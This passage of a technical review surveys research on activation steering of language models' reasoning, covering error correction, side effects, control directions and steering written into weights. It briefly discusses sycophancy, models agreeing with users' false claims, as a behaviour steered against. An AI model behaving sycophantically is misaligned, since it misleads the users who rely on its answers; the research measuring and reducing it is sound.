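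In *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) switched heads off instead. They studied seven tasks that repeat a simple operation many times, including multiplying long numbers, counting objects and two programming problems. Models can do each operation but fail as the number of steps grows, and one or two kinds of error account for most failures. In a parity puzzle with 50 actions, 78.6% of the errors came from recalling the wrong name.

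The researchers found evidence for both the right and the wrong token inside the model at these error positions. Heads in early and middle layers prepare the information, and heads in later layers write the answer into the residual stream. Some of the earlier heads amplify the wrong answer and suppress the right one. Setting the output of just one of these heads to zero often restored the right token.

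Their method, Test-time Correction of Reasoning (TCR), does this while the model writes. It watches the entropy of the next-token probabilities,

H = −Σ p(t) log p(t)

which is high when the model spreads probability over many tokens. Above a threshold, a small trained network chooses one head from a shortlist and switches it off for that prediction. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this raised accuracy by an average of 6.8 points over the seven tasks. With a perfect detector in place of the entropy threshold, average accuracy rose from 41.7% to 61.3%. The practical version thus achieved only about a third of that gain, mainly because high entropy is an imprecise sign of an error.

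*Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (2026) applies a similar idea to individual neurons. Its method steers neurons whose activity predicts correctness, and is meant to leave already correct traces unchanged.

### ChainSearch

In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model has a general direction for being on the right track, and whether steering along it helps. They trained a model with only 3 million weights on ChainSearch, a version of the number puzzle from the television programme *Countdown*. The model combines six numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, and writes BACK when it abandons a line of calculation.

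For example, the numbers might be 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, with a target of 425. If the model computes 6 × 75 = 450, it can't reach 425 with the remaining numbers and has to go back. If it computes 10 × 50 = 500, it can still subtract 75 and finish. A program can check this for every intermediate state, so each step gets an exact label without a human or another model judging it.

Early in the trace, probes predicted from the activations, well above chance, whether the final answer would be right, and their AUC reached about 0.94 by the end. The researchers then built steering vectors in three ways: from the probes' weights, from differences of means, and by directly training a vector to make a correct final answer more likely. They varied the layer, component, token position and strength, chose settings on separate data, and compared steered and unsteered answers to the same 256 problems.

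No setting gave a consistent benefit. In the tests on attention heads, steering with the difference of means corrected 5 wrong answers and made 4 right ones wrong, while the trained vector corrected 5 and made 3 wrong. Applying the probe direction to all 22 heads corrected 3 and made 7 wrong. Steering before every calculation changed more answers than steering once, but mostly for the worse.

These tests could have missed a small gain. A result of 5 repaired and 3 broken is a net gain of 0.8 points with a standard error of about 1.1, which is compatible with a true gain of up to 3 points. MAGS and trajectory-based steering produced several gains of that size. But the ChainSearch result is evidence against a large gain from the directions tested.

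Nwadike and colleagues argue that if steering a behaviour such as reflection improves accuracy, then training a vector directly for correctness should produce that improvement too. This would follow if the small model had such a behaviour to adjust, but it learned only from search traces in a fixed format, so it may have no needless reflection to remove. It also has no broader mathematical knowledge that steering could help it use.

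### Sign errors

Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) ran a larger test in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, using models with 14 to 72 billion weights. They studied one kind of wrong step, sign errors, in determinants of 4 × 4 matrices and in integration by parts. In one determinant, Qwen2.5-72B computed every product correctly but wrote a minus where the method requires a plus. It then evaluated the altered expression correctly and got 323 instead of 83.

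The researchers replayed the models' own solutions up to the sign and used the logit lens to see where in the network one sign came to score higher than the other. In all five models, this happened mostly in the last quarter of the layers, for right and wrong signs alike. They extracted a direction for minus and subtracted it at the layers that contributed most. A random direction of the same size flipped only 1 of 923 signs, so any larger effect came from the minus direction.

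The next table gives the share of signs in determinants that flipped at the highest steering strength. The researchers ran the same test on correct solutions to see whether the direction represents the error or only the minus sign.

| Model | Minus signs in wrong solutions | Minus signs in correct solutions | Plus signs in correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 39% | 59% | 10% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 34% | 63% | 79% |
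| Phi-4 14B | 3% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 95% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28% | 42% | 0% |

In four of the models, steering could turn a wrong minus into a right plus, but in each of them it flipped a larger share of the minus signs in correct solutions than in wrong ones. The direction mostly represents "this sign is a minus", and no part of it distinguishes right minuses from wrong ones. Qwen came closest to a repair on the integrals, where steering flipped 37% of the minuses in wrong solutions and none in correct ones.

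The site of the intervention may explain part of this. In Llama, the main layers were 77 and 79, counting from 0, and layer 79 is the last. As derived earlier, a fixed vector at the last layer lowers the minus sign's score in every context, whether or not the minus is correct. The cause of the error may lie in earlier layers. Agarwal and colleagues argue against this because neither sign leads in the middle of the network, but the middle layers may represent the relevant information in different coordinates, which the logit lens doesn't show.

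The intervention had almost no effect on Phi-4, although its signs were the most sharply localized. About 15 of its layers contribute to the sign. Its median lead at the error was 17.8 points of score, which means odds of about 50 million to 1 between two tokens. Removing the contributions of its top 15 layers together lowered the lead by only 1.34 points.

The researchers also tried replacing an activation just before the error with the average activation from correct solutions, but this repaired almost nothing. Replacing the activation before a correct sign with the average from wrong solutions made the sign wrong in 79 of 107 cases in Mistral.

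The researchers in the sign study fixed their predictions and pass marks before they scored new cases, which is an unusually strong safeguard against choosing favourable results afterwards. Of the 29 predictions, 23 held, including the prediction that Phi-4 would resist steering. But they scored only the sign, so the flip rates don't measure how often steering corrected a full solution. At high strength, many of the steered models' full solutions ended without a usable answer.

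### Overthinking on medical questions

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) focuses on errors that a model should be able to avoid. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered each medical exam question ten times. If at least six answers were right, Liu labelled the wrong ones "overthinking". The label describes a pattern across the ten answers and doesn't show that the model reasoned for too long.

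A probe distinguished overthinking traces from correct ones with 81.5% accuracy. Accuracy was lower, at 71.6%, for distinguishing overthinking from other kinds of failure, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common class. Liu then tried 29 configurations of fixed linear steering on 1,273 test questions, varying the vector's source, the steering strength, and the number of layers and directions. None reliably improved accuracy on the questions. Vectors built for particular kinds of failure changed it by −0.2 points (95% interval: −2.8 to +2.4).

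Steering did change 38 to 56% of the answers in three conditions that Liu examined closely. The same code steered refusals successfully, so a programming fault is unlikely to explain the finding. The 29 tests share the same questions and use related vectors, so they are weaker evidence than 29 independent tests would be. But similar results on a Qwen model and on science questions make the finding more general.

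Liu's explanation is that the signal for overthinking overlaps with activity the model needs to answer the question. About 88% of the overthinking direction is shared with a general difference between correct and wrong traces. Adding this shared part, which points from wrong traces towards correct ones, lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. Removing the overthinking direction corrected 131 wrong answers but made 177 correct ones wrong, lowering accuracy by 3.6 points. Removing a single random direction instead raised accuracy by 0.3 points on average across ten such directions.

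One intervention did help. Liu trained a small neural network to compute a correction from each activation, so the correction's direction could vary with context. This fixed 140 wrong answers and made 104 right ones wrong, a net gain of 2.8 points. The errors can also be fixed with more compute, since taking the most common of ten sampled answers gained 7.4 points.

### Why a readable error can resist correction

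A probe may read information that the rest of the network doesn't use. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and later layers use only the first to choose the next token. The second is 1 after a wrong step and 0 after a right one. A probe on the second coordinate is then perfectly accurate, but changing that coordinate from 1 to 0 has no effect on the text.

In Liu's experiments, by contrast, changing the direction had large effects. A direction can carry both a sign of the error and something the model needs. If the second coordinate also held an intermediate result, setting it to 0 would erase that result too. Liu notes that the data fit another account equally well, in which the direction is itself necessary for correct reasoning. On either account, a probe's accuracy at detecting errors is a poor guide to which direction to change.

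Detecting errors can be useful even without steering. When Liu used a probe to choose among ten sampled answers, accuracy rose by 5.3 points. This works because the probe only has to rank complete answers, whereas steering has to correct a wrong answer partway through.

Steering is also harder when several layers write the same signal, because the others can make up for a change to one of them. In the sign study, removing the minus direction from any one layer had almost no effect, except at Llama's final layers. Removing it from the five main layers together greatly reduced the lead of the wrong sign in Llama, and in Qwen on determinants. Qwen also has a layer that pushes back towards plus when plus is right, and the steering left this layer unchanged.

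Steering may also begin too late, after the model has settled on a line of reasoning. Liu cites an experiment by Zur and colleagues (2025) in which steering failed at that point, even though the model's activations still showed uncertainty. The RAAS data are consistent with this, since replacing a late step changed the outcome much less often than replacing an early one.

Part of this commitment comes from the earlier wrong steps, which steering leaves in the text. *Contextual Drag* (2026) showed 11 models wrong draft solutions before they solved a problem. Performance fell by 10 to 20%, even when the models explicitly checked the drafts. In tests by von Recum and colleagues, models usually recovered from planted errors, but each error was planted in a trace that had been correct until then. A complete wrong solution probably gives the model more reasons to repeat it.

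### When a model recovers from the steering itself

A model can sometimes undo the effect of steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and mathematical topics while steering them towards something unrelated. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B began to explain probability in terms of body positions, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to the question while the steering was still on.

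Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of steered trials. The smaller models did so in fewer than 1%. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 trials. These figures include only explicit restarts, so models may recover more often than the figures show.

Part of the effect comes from the text. When an unsteered model was given the beginning of an off-topic answer, it tried to correct itself in 7 to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those attempts succeeded. Active steering made recovery harder: the model tried to correct itself in only 2 to 3% of cases, and about half of those attempts succeeded. But the text doesn't explain the whole effect. The steered model stayed on topic better after a spontaneous correction than after the researchers supplied an on-topic passage of the same length.

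McKenzie and colleagues also found 26 internal features associated with self-correction. Setting them to zero lowered the rate of successful recovery from 3.8% to 2.8%, so they account for some of the resistance but not most of it.

The low rates make this an unlikely explanation for the failures in ChainSearch and the medical study, which used smaller models. The experiment also steered towards unrelated topics, which are easier to notice than a slightly altered calculation. The experiment is more relevant to the risks of constant steering. If constant steering makes a model less able to recover from an off-topic start, it may also interfere with corrections the model would have made by itself.

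### Where the two sets of studies differ

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Task | When it intervenes | Main comparison | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues (RAAS) | Mathematics and science | At tokens that resemble a failing move | Averaged and shuffled vectors | +2 to +21 points |
| Sun and colleagues | School mathematics | Before a step, if off the usual path | Unsteered model | About +1 point overall |
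| Li, Guruprasad and colleagues (MAGS) | Mathematics and code | When a head drifts past a threshold | Three other inference methods | +0.7 to +5.2 points |
| Li, Li and colleagues (TCR) | Tasks with many repeated steps | At uncertain tokens | Perfect error detector | +6.8 points on average |
| Nwadike and colleagues | Number puzzle | At set points in the trace | Same problems unsteered, random heads | About zero |
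| Agarwal and colleagues | Determinants and integrals | At the sign | Random direction, correct solutions | Flips right and wrong signs |
| Liu | Medical questions | Throughout the answer | Random directions, refusal steering | About zero, or a loss |

Timing is the most obvious difference, because all four positive methods act only when some signal indicates trouble. That protects correct steps, but it can't fully explain the positive results. In a test on 300 questions, Liu steered only when a probe signalled a problem and found no significant improvement. In the sign study, the intervention came at exactly the right token and still flipped more of the correct minus signs than of the incorrect ones.

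The form of the correction may matter more. RAAS mixes its vectors differently for each token, trajectory-based steering and MAGS compute the change from the current activation, and TCR removes whatever the chosen head would have contributed. The studies with negative results mostly used one fixed direction. Accuracy improved when Liu let a trained network compute the correction instead. Similarly, Cai and colleagues found that steering near the output of long-trace models worked better when its strength depended on the activation.

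However, making the size of the change depend on the activation isn't enough by itself. Removing a direction also does this, and it lowered the score of Liu's model by 3.6 points. MAGS removes directions in a similar way, but only in selected heads and only beyond a threshold. Running MAGS with random subspaces of the same size, at the same moments, would show whether its gain depends on its learned error directions.

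Tasks also differ in whether the right answer is available inside the model. In the TCR tasks, the right token was often present but outweighed by another, so switching off one head could restore it. In the sign study, activations from correct solutions contained little that could repair an error. An available answer helps but doesn't guarantee that steering will work, since Liu's model usually answered the same questions correctly when sampled again.

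The type of model could also matter. Only RAAS reports its main results on models trained to write long reasoning traces. *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM* found that steering against errors such as neglecting base rates worked on an ordinary Llama model but transferred poorly to the version distilled from R1. So neither a failure in Liu's chat model nor a success with MAGS settles what would happen in a reasoning model.

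Some of the disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Liu's interval for targeted steering includes gains of up to 2.4 points, and the ChainSearch counts are consistent with a gain of up to about 3. Trajectory-based steering gained about one point overall, and most MAGS gains were below 4. A true benefit of one or two points would fit all of these results. It would not explain the results of RAAS on AIME 2024 or TCR with a perfect detector, so those two are the strongest candidates for a large effect.

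The TCR experiments come closest to showing that steering can repair a wrong step, because the researchers found the first wrong token and restored the right one by removing a single head. However, each step in their tasks is simple and the same few errors recur, which may not be true of a long proof or an unfamiliar contest problem. The results for RAAS, trajectory-based steering and MAGS are less direct evidence because they are based on final answers, and a model can reach a right answer by taking a different route from the start.

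## How is non-target drift measured?

Steering that helps a model solve one more problem in a hundred may also make it terser, vaguer or more likely to contradict itself. Researchers look for such changes in the model's activations, next-token probabilities, non-target behaviours and task performance. Activation measurements detect very small changes but reveal little about whether they matter, while task scores measure something that matters directly to users but miss most of what changed.

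### Activations

A simple way to measure drift is to run a model with and without steering and compare the activations at each layer. In a reasoning trace, the differences come partly from the steering itself and partly from the changed text, which would produce different activations even with the steering off.

Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, separated these effects in hybrid models, which can either write a long trace first (thinking mode) or answer without one (non-thinking mode). Their steering vector was

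v = (mean activation in thinking mode) − (mean activation in non-thinking mode)

Adding αv with α = 1 shifts the model's activations by the full average distance between non-thinking and thinking modes. In Qwen3-8B, doing this at layer 20 for every token generated in non-thinking mode raised accuracy on 120 contest problems from 17.8% to 33.5%. Setting α = 2 raised it to 45.1%, compared with 55.7% in thinking mode.

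They then ran the finished answers through the same model with steering off. For both runs, they measured how far the activations had moved along v compared with the model's unsteered answers, in units of the length of v. They define total drift as the shift during steering, and behavioural drift as the shift that remains when the unsteered model reads the same text.

Suppose α = 1 and, at layer 20, total drift is 1.3 and behavioural drift is 0.3. The difference of 1.0 comes from the added vector. Below layer 20 the two measures agree, because those layers process the same tokens in both runs and never receive the vector. Above layer 20, the difference shows how much of the vector's effect remains after the later layers have processed it. In the experiments, total drift peaked at layer 20 and then declined. Behavioural drift was smaller but appeared at every layer, including those below layer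 20.

Behavioural drift is a better measure of how steering changed a trace than total drift, which includes the steering vector itself. To measure non-target drift the same way, a researcher could steer against loops, run the resulting traces through the unsteered model, and measure the shift along a direction for uncertainty. This would still miss any shift perpendicular to the directions the researcher chose.

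The size of an activation shift is also a poor guide to its importance, because later layers may not use the direction of the shift. Raw distances between activations therefore need to be weighted by how much the output depends on each direction.

### Next-token probabilities

KL divergence avoids this problem because it measures changes in what the model is likely to write. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, a procedure for auditing steering vectors, compute it on neutral prompts that have nothing to do with the target behaviour:

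κ = average over neutral prompts x of KL(p(·|x) ‖ p_steered(·|x))

They use a horizon of 16 tokens and adjust the strength of each vector until κ is between 0.09 and 0.11. For scale, the earlier three-token example, in which the probability of "Wait" rose from 24% to 47%, has a divergence of 0.11 at a single token.

This measure can detect changes that nobody thought to look for, but it doesn't show what they are. Moving a given amount of probability from "so" to "thus" produces the same divergence as moving it from "plus" to "minus", although only the second change would make a calculation wrong.

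The result also depends on the prompts. As shown earlier, a bias against "Wait" has little effect where the model was unlikely to write that word, which is probably almost everywhere in a recipe or a business letter. The effect can be much larger in a reasoning trace where the model is about to check its work. A low κ on everyday prompts therefore doesn't show that steering preserves useful checks.

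Long traces are also a difficulty because the divergences at individual tokens add up. If the divergence averages 0.001 nats per token along unsteered traces of 10,000 tokens, it totals 10 nats over a whole trace. The steered model then gives a typical unsteered trace about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times less probability than the original model does. Over 16 tokens, the same average would total only 0.016 nats.

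### Other behaviours

Finding out which behaviours have changed requires reading the text and scoring it. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) did this for 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness, initiative, concision and admitting uncertainty. They built difference-of-means vectors for two Gemma models and a Qwen model, none of which writes long reasoning traces. In each model, between 47 and 52 of the vectors reliably changed their target behaviour.

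They applied each of these vectors at five strengths to 96 prompts, with four answers per prompt and strength. Another language model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, from 1 to 4. For each prompt, the researchers fitted a straight line to the scores as the strength increased, then averaged the slopes over the prompts. The side effect on a behaviour is this average slope multiplied by the width of the usable range, which ends where the text starts to break down. For example, if the score for thoroughness rises by 0.1 per unit of strength and the usable range is 4 units wide, the side effect on thoroughness is 0.4 points. In the larger Gemma model, the behaviour called verification tendency had no usable range.

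Steering one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average, depending on the model. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while steering in random directions changed scores by about 0.007. The number of side effects varied widely. In the smaller Gemma model, steering initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent affected 9.

A single pattern, from elaborate answers to terse ones, accounted for about 64% of the variation in these effects. Initiative and depth of explanation, for example, rose together while concision fell, or the reverse. If the vectors used to shorten reasoning traces also point towards terseness, they could make a model explain less in answers that need no long reasoning. The experiment did not include such vectors, so this is a guess, but it would be easy to check.

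Two behaviours can also have opposite side effects on each other. In the smaller Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects in both directions, 18 to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

The cosine between two steering vectors is the same in both directions, so it can't predict when one behaviour affects another more than the reverse. Raw cosine explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of its variants explained 23%. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tested seven behaviours in four chat models and likewise found that the angle between two vectors only modestly predicted their effects on each other. A small cosine with the vector for refusing harmful requests therefore doesn't show that steering leaves refusals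 unchanged.

Ong and colleagues developed a better forecast that requires no steering. They ran the model on ordinary prompts and recorded its activations at the layer where they would inject the vector and at a layer four or five steps higher. From these records they fitted a matrix W that predicts the higher activation from the lower one, and a linear probe r for each behaviour at the higher layer. The forecast for the effect of vector vᵢ on behaviour j is

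(W vᵢ) · rⱼ

In two dimensions, let v = (1, 0) be the steering vector for thoroughness and r = (0, 1) the probe for admitting uncertainty. Their dot product, v · r, is 0, which predicts that steering thoroughness has no effect on admitting uncertainty. But if the layers in between turn v into Wv = (0.5, 0.8), the prediction becomes Wv · r = 0.8, an increase. Because the formula uses a vector for the steered behaviour and a probe for the affected one, it can also predict that steering towards one behaviour increases a second, while steering towards the second decreases the first.

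Among the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the sign right 68 to 78% of the time, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. It was worse at predicting size, and picking the behaviours that tend to react to any steering identified the largest effects more accurately. The test covered only the 37 to 46 behaviours in each model that probes could recognise well. Because the method gets a quarter to a third of the signs wrong, it can help a researcher decide what to test first but can't replace the tests.

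The scores come from a language model. A second model's scores closely matched the first's, but blind human ratings reproduced the ordering on only four of fifteen selected behaviours.

A list of behaviours drawn up in advance can also miss the ones that change. In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead built their list from the models' answers. They steered three chat models with vectors for eleven traits, such as seeking wealth or preferring immediate rewards, and asked a language model to describe how the steered answers differed from the unsteered ones. One person merged the resulting 1,028 descriptions into 26 properties, and the researchers kept the 15 on which the language model's scores agreed reasonably well with a human's.

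Steering significantly changed the text in 424 of 495 tests (86%), which covered every combination of 3 models, 11 traits and 15 properties. Steered answers were more ambiguous in 94% of the tests for that property and more contradictory in 91% of the tests for that one. Reasoning depth, another of the properties, rose in Qwen3-8B but fell in the Llama and Gemma models. Vectors not intended to affect reasoning can therefore increase or decrease how much reasoning a model displays, depending on the model. The scores don't measure whether the reasoning was valid.

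Perplexity, a common measure of text quality based on how improbable the text is under a language model, would not have detected most of this. Its correlation with the 15 properties never exceeded 0.38.

Adarsh and colleagues also tried to undo the changes by adding a second vector for the affected property. This restored the original score in 78% of cases, and the model kept the intended preference in about 93%. The correction worked in 96% of cases where steering had added reasoning depth, but in only 63% where steering had reduced it. These rates are somewhat generous because the researchers tried several strengths for each answer and counted a success if any worked. When they read 484 of the successful answers, they found repetition in 16%, which suggests that correcting one kind of drift can introduce another.

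### Task performance

Test accuracy is the most familiar measure, but it is easy to misread because gains and losses cancel out. Suppose steering corrects 40 wrong answers on a 500-problem test and breaks 35 right ones. Accuracy rises by 1 percentage point, but the outcome has changed on 75 problems. Another method might correct 5 answers and break none, for the same gain. A user who relied on the model for problems it already solved would notice the difference.

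The two results also differ in reliability. The standard error of the gain is roughly the square root of the number of changed outcomes, divided by the number of problems. For the first method it is √75 / 500, or 1.7 points, which is larger than the gain. For the second it is √5 / 500, or about 0.4 points.

Token sampling can change outcomes even without steering. If a model solves a problem with probability p, two unsteered runs have different outcomes on that problem with probability 2p(1 − p). Suppose the model solves each of 150 of the 500 problems half the time, and always or never solves the rest. Two unsteered runs would then differ on 75 problems on average, as many as in the first example. A count of repaired and broken answers therefore needs a second unsteered run for comparison, or several samples per problem.

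Liu and Honavar sampled 16 answers to each problem, which let them compare success rates problem by problem. The problems that gained most from steering also tended to gain most from thinking mode, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.73. This supports their view that the vector partly restores thinking mode, which a rise in average accuracy alone could not show.

The same breakdown explained why MiniCPM4.1-8B's accuracy fell from 46.1% to 42.1% when α was raised from 1.5 to 2. The share of answers that reached the token limit rose from 4.9% to 14.0%. On the problems where no answer reached the limit, the model did equally well at both strengths. The extra steering had made the answers too long for the limit, but the drop in average accuracy alone would have looked like worse reasoning.

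Testing only cases that need repair can miss the damage entirely. Luo and colleagues steered models against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user claims. They wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user is wrong and one in which the user is right. Across two models and two scoring methods, all four results improved when the user was wrong, but three got worse when the user was right. In those three, steering seems to have made the model contradict the user more, regardless of the facts. Agarwal and colleagues found the equivalent in reasoning when they tested their minus direction on both correct and wrong solutions.

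Harabor, Ye and colleagues report in *Ghost Hunt*, a LessWrong post from November 2026, that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers. Many of these tests only compare the scores of a few answer options, so a steered model can give the correct option the highest score and still fall into a loop when it has to write out a solution. Raj chose steering strengths that kept losses on three multiple-choice benchmarks within a set limit, but found that the same settings could still harm other abilities and that their effects carried over unevenly to free-form answers.

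Automatic scoring can also show harm that human raters don't find in written answers. In the sycophancy experiment, under both automatic scoring methods, steering made DeepSeek-V2-Lite do worse with users who were right. But human raters found no loss for those users in the model's written answers, and the share of answers that told mistaken users the correct fact rose by 17 points. Qwen3-14B had passed one of the automatic tests, yet its written answers to mistaken users improved by less than 2 points. The written answers were capped at 64 tokens and nearly all reached the cap, so the comparison covers only the opening of a reply.

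### Does the effect belong to the direction?

Any sufficiently strong push changes a model's output. To credit a change to a particular direction, researchers compare it with other directions, most often random vectors of the same length. The comparison is less fair than it looks, because vectors of equal length can disturb the output very unequally. For a small push of strength c along v,

κ ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

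where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how sensitive the next-token probabilities are to a push in each direction. Suppose that F has 4 and 0.25 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A push of 0.2 along the first axis gives κ = 0.08, while the same push along the second gives only 0.005. The second needs a strength of 0.8 to disturb the output as much as the first.

Luo and colleagues therefore give every direction the strength that produces the same κ on neutral prompts. They compared a vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B with 960 others, in three groups of 320. The first group contained random vectors, and the second contained random combinations of the eight directions along which the activations vary most. For the third, they shuffled the labels by reversing a random selection of the differences between the paired examples behind the real vector, then averaged all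 the differences again. They measured each vector's effect as the change in the gap between the scores of the two possible answers. The real vector's effect was 4.23.

| Comparison directions | 95% had an effect below | Stronger than the real vector | Cosine of at least 0.5 with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Random within the main eight directions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 8% |
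| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25% |

The random vectors had an average effect of 1.12, about a quarter of the real vector's, which is a reason for caution about controls matched only on length. For example, the random direction in the sign study was the same length as the minus direction but may have disturbed the model less overall. A random direction matched on κ might have flipped more signs.

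The real vector clearly beat both random groups but narrowly failed to beat the shuffled one at the strict threshold the researchers had set in advance. The last column helps explain why. Suppose four pairs all have the difference (1, 0), so the real vector is (1, 0). Reversing one makes the average (0.5, 0), and scaling this to the required strength brings back the real vector exactly. Shuffling removes the direction only if the reversed differences happen to cancel out the others.

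Using more pairs doesn't solve this problem. Let dᵢ be the difference for pair i, and u the unit vector along the average difference. The typical size of the cosine between a shuffled vector and the real one is roughly

A = rms(dᵢ · u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

where rms is the square root of the mean square over all pairs. The number of pairs cancels out of this ratio, which depends only on how much of each difference lies along the common direction. In the four-pair example, A = 1. For the sycophancy vector it was 0.61, and the measured value was 0.58. All four shuffled vectors that beat the real one had cosines above 0.8 with it, so they were largely copies of it.

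Failing to beat shuffled vectors is weak evidence against a direction. Beating random vectors doesn't show that the exact direction matters, since vectors with a cosine of only about 0.3 to the real one had 73% of its effect. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing these cosines with the result, though their detailed comparison covers only one behaviour at one layer of one model. In Raj's tests on a wider set of models and behaviours, the real vectors substantially outperformed length-matched, label-shuffled and KL-matched controls.

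Another useful control is to steer with a meaningful vector for something else. Liu and Honavar built one from the tidy solution a model writes after thinking, again using its non-thinking answers as the baseline. Adding this vector to Qwen3-8B with α = 1 cut the average answer from 4,268 tokens to 2,057 and lowered accuracy slightly, from 17.8% to 15.9%. The thinking vector had raised accuracy to 33.5%, despite having a smaller norm. The drop in length shows that the control affected the model, so its failure to raise accuracy is informative.

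Liu and Honavar also ran the experiment in reverse, on models that had received further training in non-thinking mode. They measured how far training had moved each model along the thinking vector and subtracted that shift. As controls, they did the same for the tidy-solution direction and for random directions. In the two Qwen models, training had produced almost no movement along the control directions, so subtracting it barely changed accuracy, and these controls are uninformative. In MiniCPM4.1-8B, the shift along the tidy-solution direction was about half as large as the one along the thinking vector. Subtracting the tidy-solution shift changed accuracy from 43.6% to 45.1%, while subtracting the thinking shift lowered it to 30.4%. Of these reverse tests, the one on MiniCPM4.1-8B therefore gives the best evidence that the thinking direction matters.

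## Can the steering be written into the weights without disturbing the rest?

Activation steering normally needs extra code that changes the activations while the model generates text. Researchers can instead change the weights so that the model produces the shifted activations by itself, which lets standard software run it. However, the changed weights are used in every computation, including those that need no steering. In one experiment, a model's reasoning became almost a quarter shorter at about the same accuracy, but the model's activations moved further in unintended directions than in the intended one.

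### Knowing the answer and stopping

Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026), in *The Halt Vector*, studied the 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model. Its confidence in the right answer typically levelled off after about 1,650 tokens, but the same traces ran to a median of about 3,700. Compared with stopping at the best moment, thinking to the end changed a right answer to a wrong one on 21.0% of problems and a wrong answer to a right one on only 5.1%. Stopping at the best moment would have raised accuracy on their development problems from 66.4% to 82.3%, but this is an upper bound, because finding that moment requires an answer key, which a model in use doesn't have.

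Ordinary training did little to close this gap. Reinforcement learning with a penalty on length shortened thinking by only 5.9% on problems from AMC, another American mathematics contest. The reward is a single number for a trace of about 5,000 tokens, so it carries little information about where the model should have stopped. Training on traces cut off at the right place didn't work either, because the tokens that end the thinking made up only 0.34% of the training loss. Giving those tokens more weight did shorten the traces, but accuracy fell by 4 points when traces were 13% shorter and by 24 points when they were 49% shorter.

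Jayabahu and Adeleke therefore separated when to stop from how to make the model stop. To decide when, they cut a trace at some point, append a short text that ends the thinking and asks for the answer, and grade the answer. The forced-answer point is the earliest cut at which this answer is right. In the shirt trace that went from 100 euros to 96, it might come just after "80 euros is four fifths of the old price", and everything from "Wait" onwards would be surplus. Later cuts don't have to give the right answer too, so a lucky guess could place the point too early. Finding the point also requires the answer key, which limits the method to training.

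### A direction for stopping

To make the model stop, they built a difference-of-means direction from 457 correct traces. In each trace, they found the point from which the model's probability for the first token of the right answer stays at 0.9 or above, then subtracted the mean activation before that point from the mean after it. Topic and difficulty largely cancel, as with MAGS, but here the reason is that both means come from the same trace. Position in the trace does not cancel.

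The vector probably works partly because of the difference in position, as Jayabahu and Adeleke acknowledge. Pushing the model towards its state late in a trace also pushes it to commit to an answer and stop, as it does at that stage.

They tested the direction by adding it at one layer throughout the trace:

h + (α/100) · ‖h̄‖ · û

Here û is the direction scaled to length 1, ‖h̄‖ is the average length of an activation, and α is the steering strength as a percentage of that length. Without steering, the model solved 72% of the 64 test problems, and its median reasoning trace was 4,746 tokens long. The table shows the effects of two steering strengths at each of four layers, with the model's layers numbered from 0 to 27. A correlation near −1 means stronger steering reliably gave shorter traces.

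| Layer | Correlation of strength and length | Tokens at +10 | Accuracy at +10 | Tokens at +25 | Accuracy at +25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.63 | 981 | 14% | 27 | 0% |
| 12 | −0.44 | 3,685 | 28% | 8,192 | 2% |
| 18 | −0.82 | 3,256 | 56% | 18 | 12% |
| 24 | −0.24 | 4,619 | 72% | 3,180 | 61% |

Jayabahu and Adeleke chose layer 18, where they had the strongest control over length. Steering there at +10 lowered accuracy by 16 points, but it started at the beginning of the trace. Steering that starts only after the forced-answer point should do less harm, because the model should already be able to answer correctly by then.

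Layer 18 isn't clearly the best choice in the table, however. At layer 24, a strength of +25 shortened the traces by 33% and left accuracy at 61%, while +10 at layer 18 shortened them by 31% and left accuracy at 56%. The accuracy difference is only about three problems, too few to establish that layer 24 is better. But all the training that followed targeted layer 18, so nobody knows how well a later layer would have worked.

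### The writer and the reader

Jayabahu and Adeleke next trained the model to produce the steered activation on its own. They split the network at layer 18 into what they call the writer, the lower part that produces the activation, and the reader, the upper part that turns it into text. They trained a LoRA adapter on the writer and froze the reader so that it would keep responding to the direction in the same way.

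Their first objective rewarded the writer for a large projection onto û after the forced-answer point. It had the opposite of the intended effect. In the strongest run, traces on the 24 training problems became 43% longer, accuracy fell from 81.2% to 57.3%, and the share of traces in which the model finished thinking fell from 95% to 61%. Runs with a smaller projection did less damage but also made the traces longer.

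Very different activations can have the same projection, because it is a single number. Jayabahu and Adeleke measured it as a cosine, which can rise just because the rest of the activation shrinks. With û = (1, 0), the activation (3, 4) has a cosine of 0.6, while (3, 2.25) has a cosine of 0.8, although its component along û is still 3. This change would register as progress on the training target, but the part of the model that reads the activation would receive a different second coordinate and no extra push towards stopping.

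To measure such changes, they split each activation into a part along û and a remainder:

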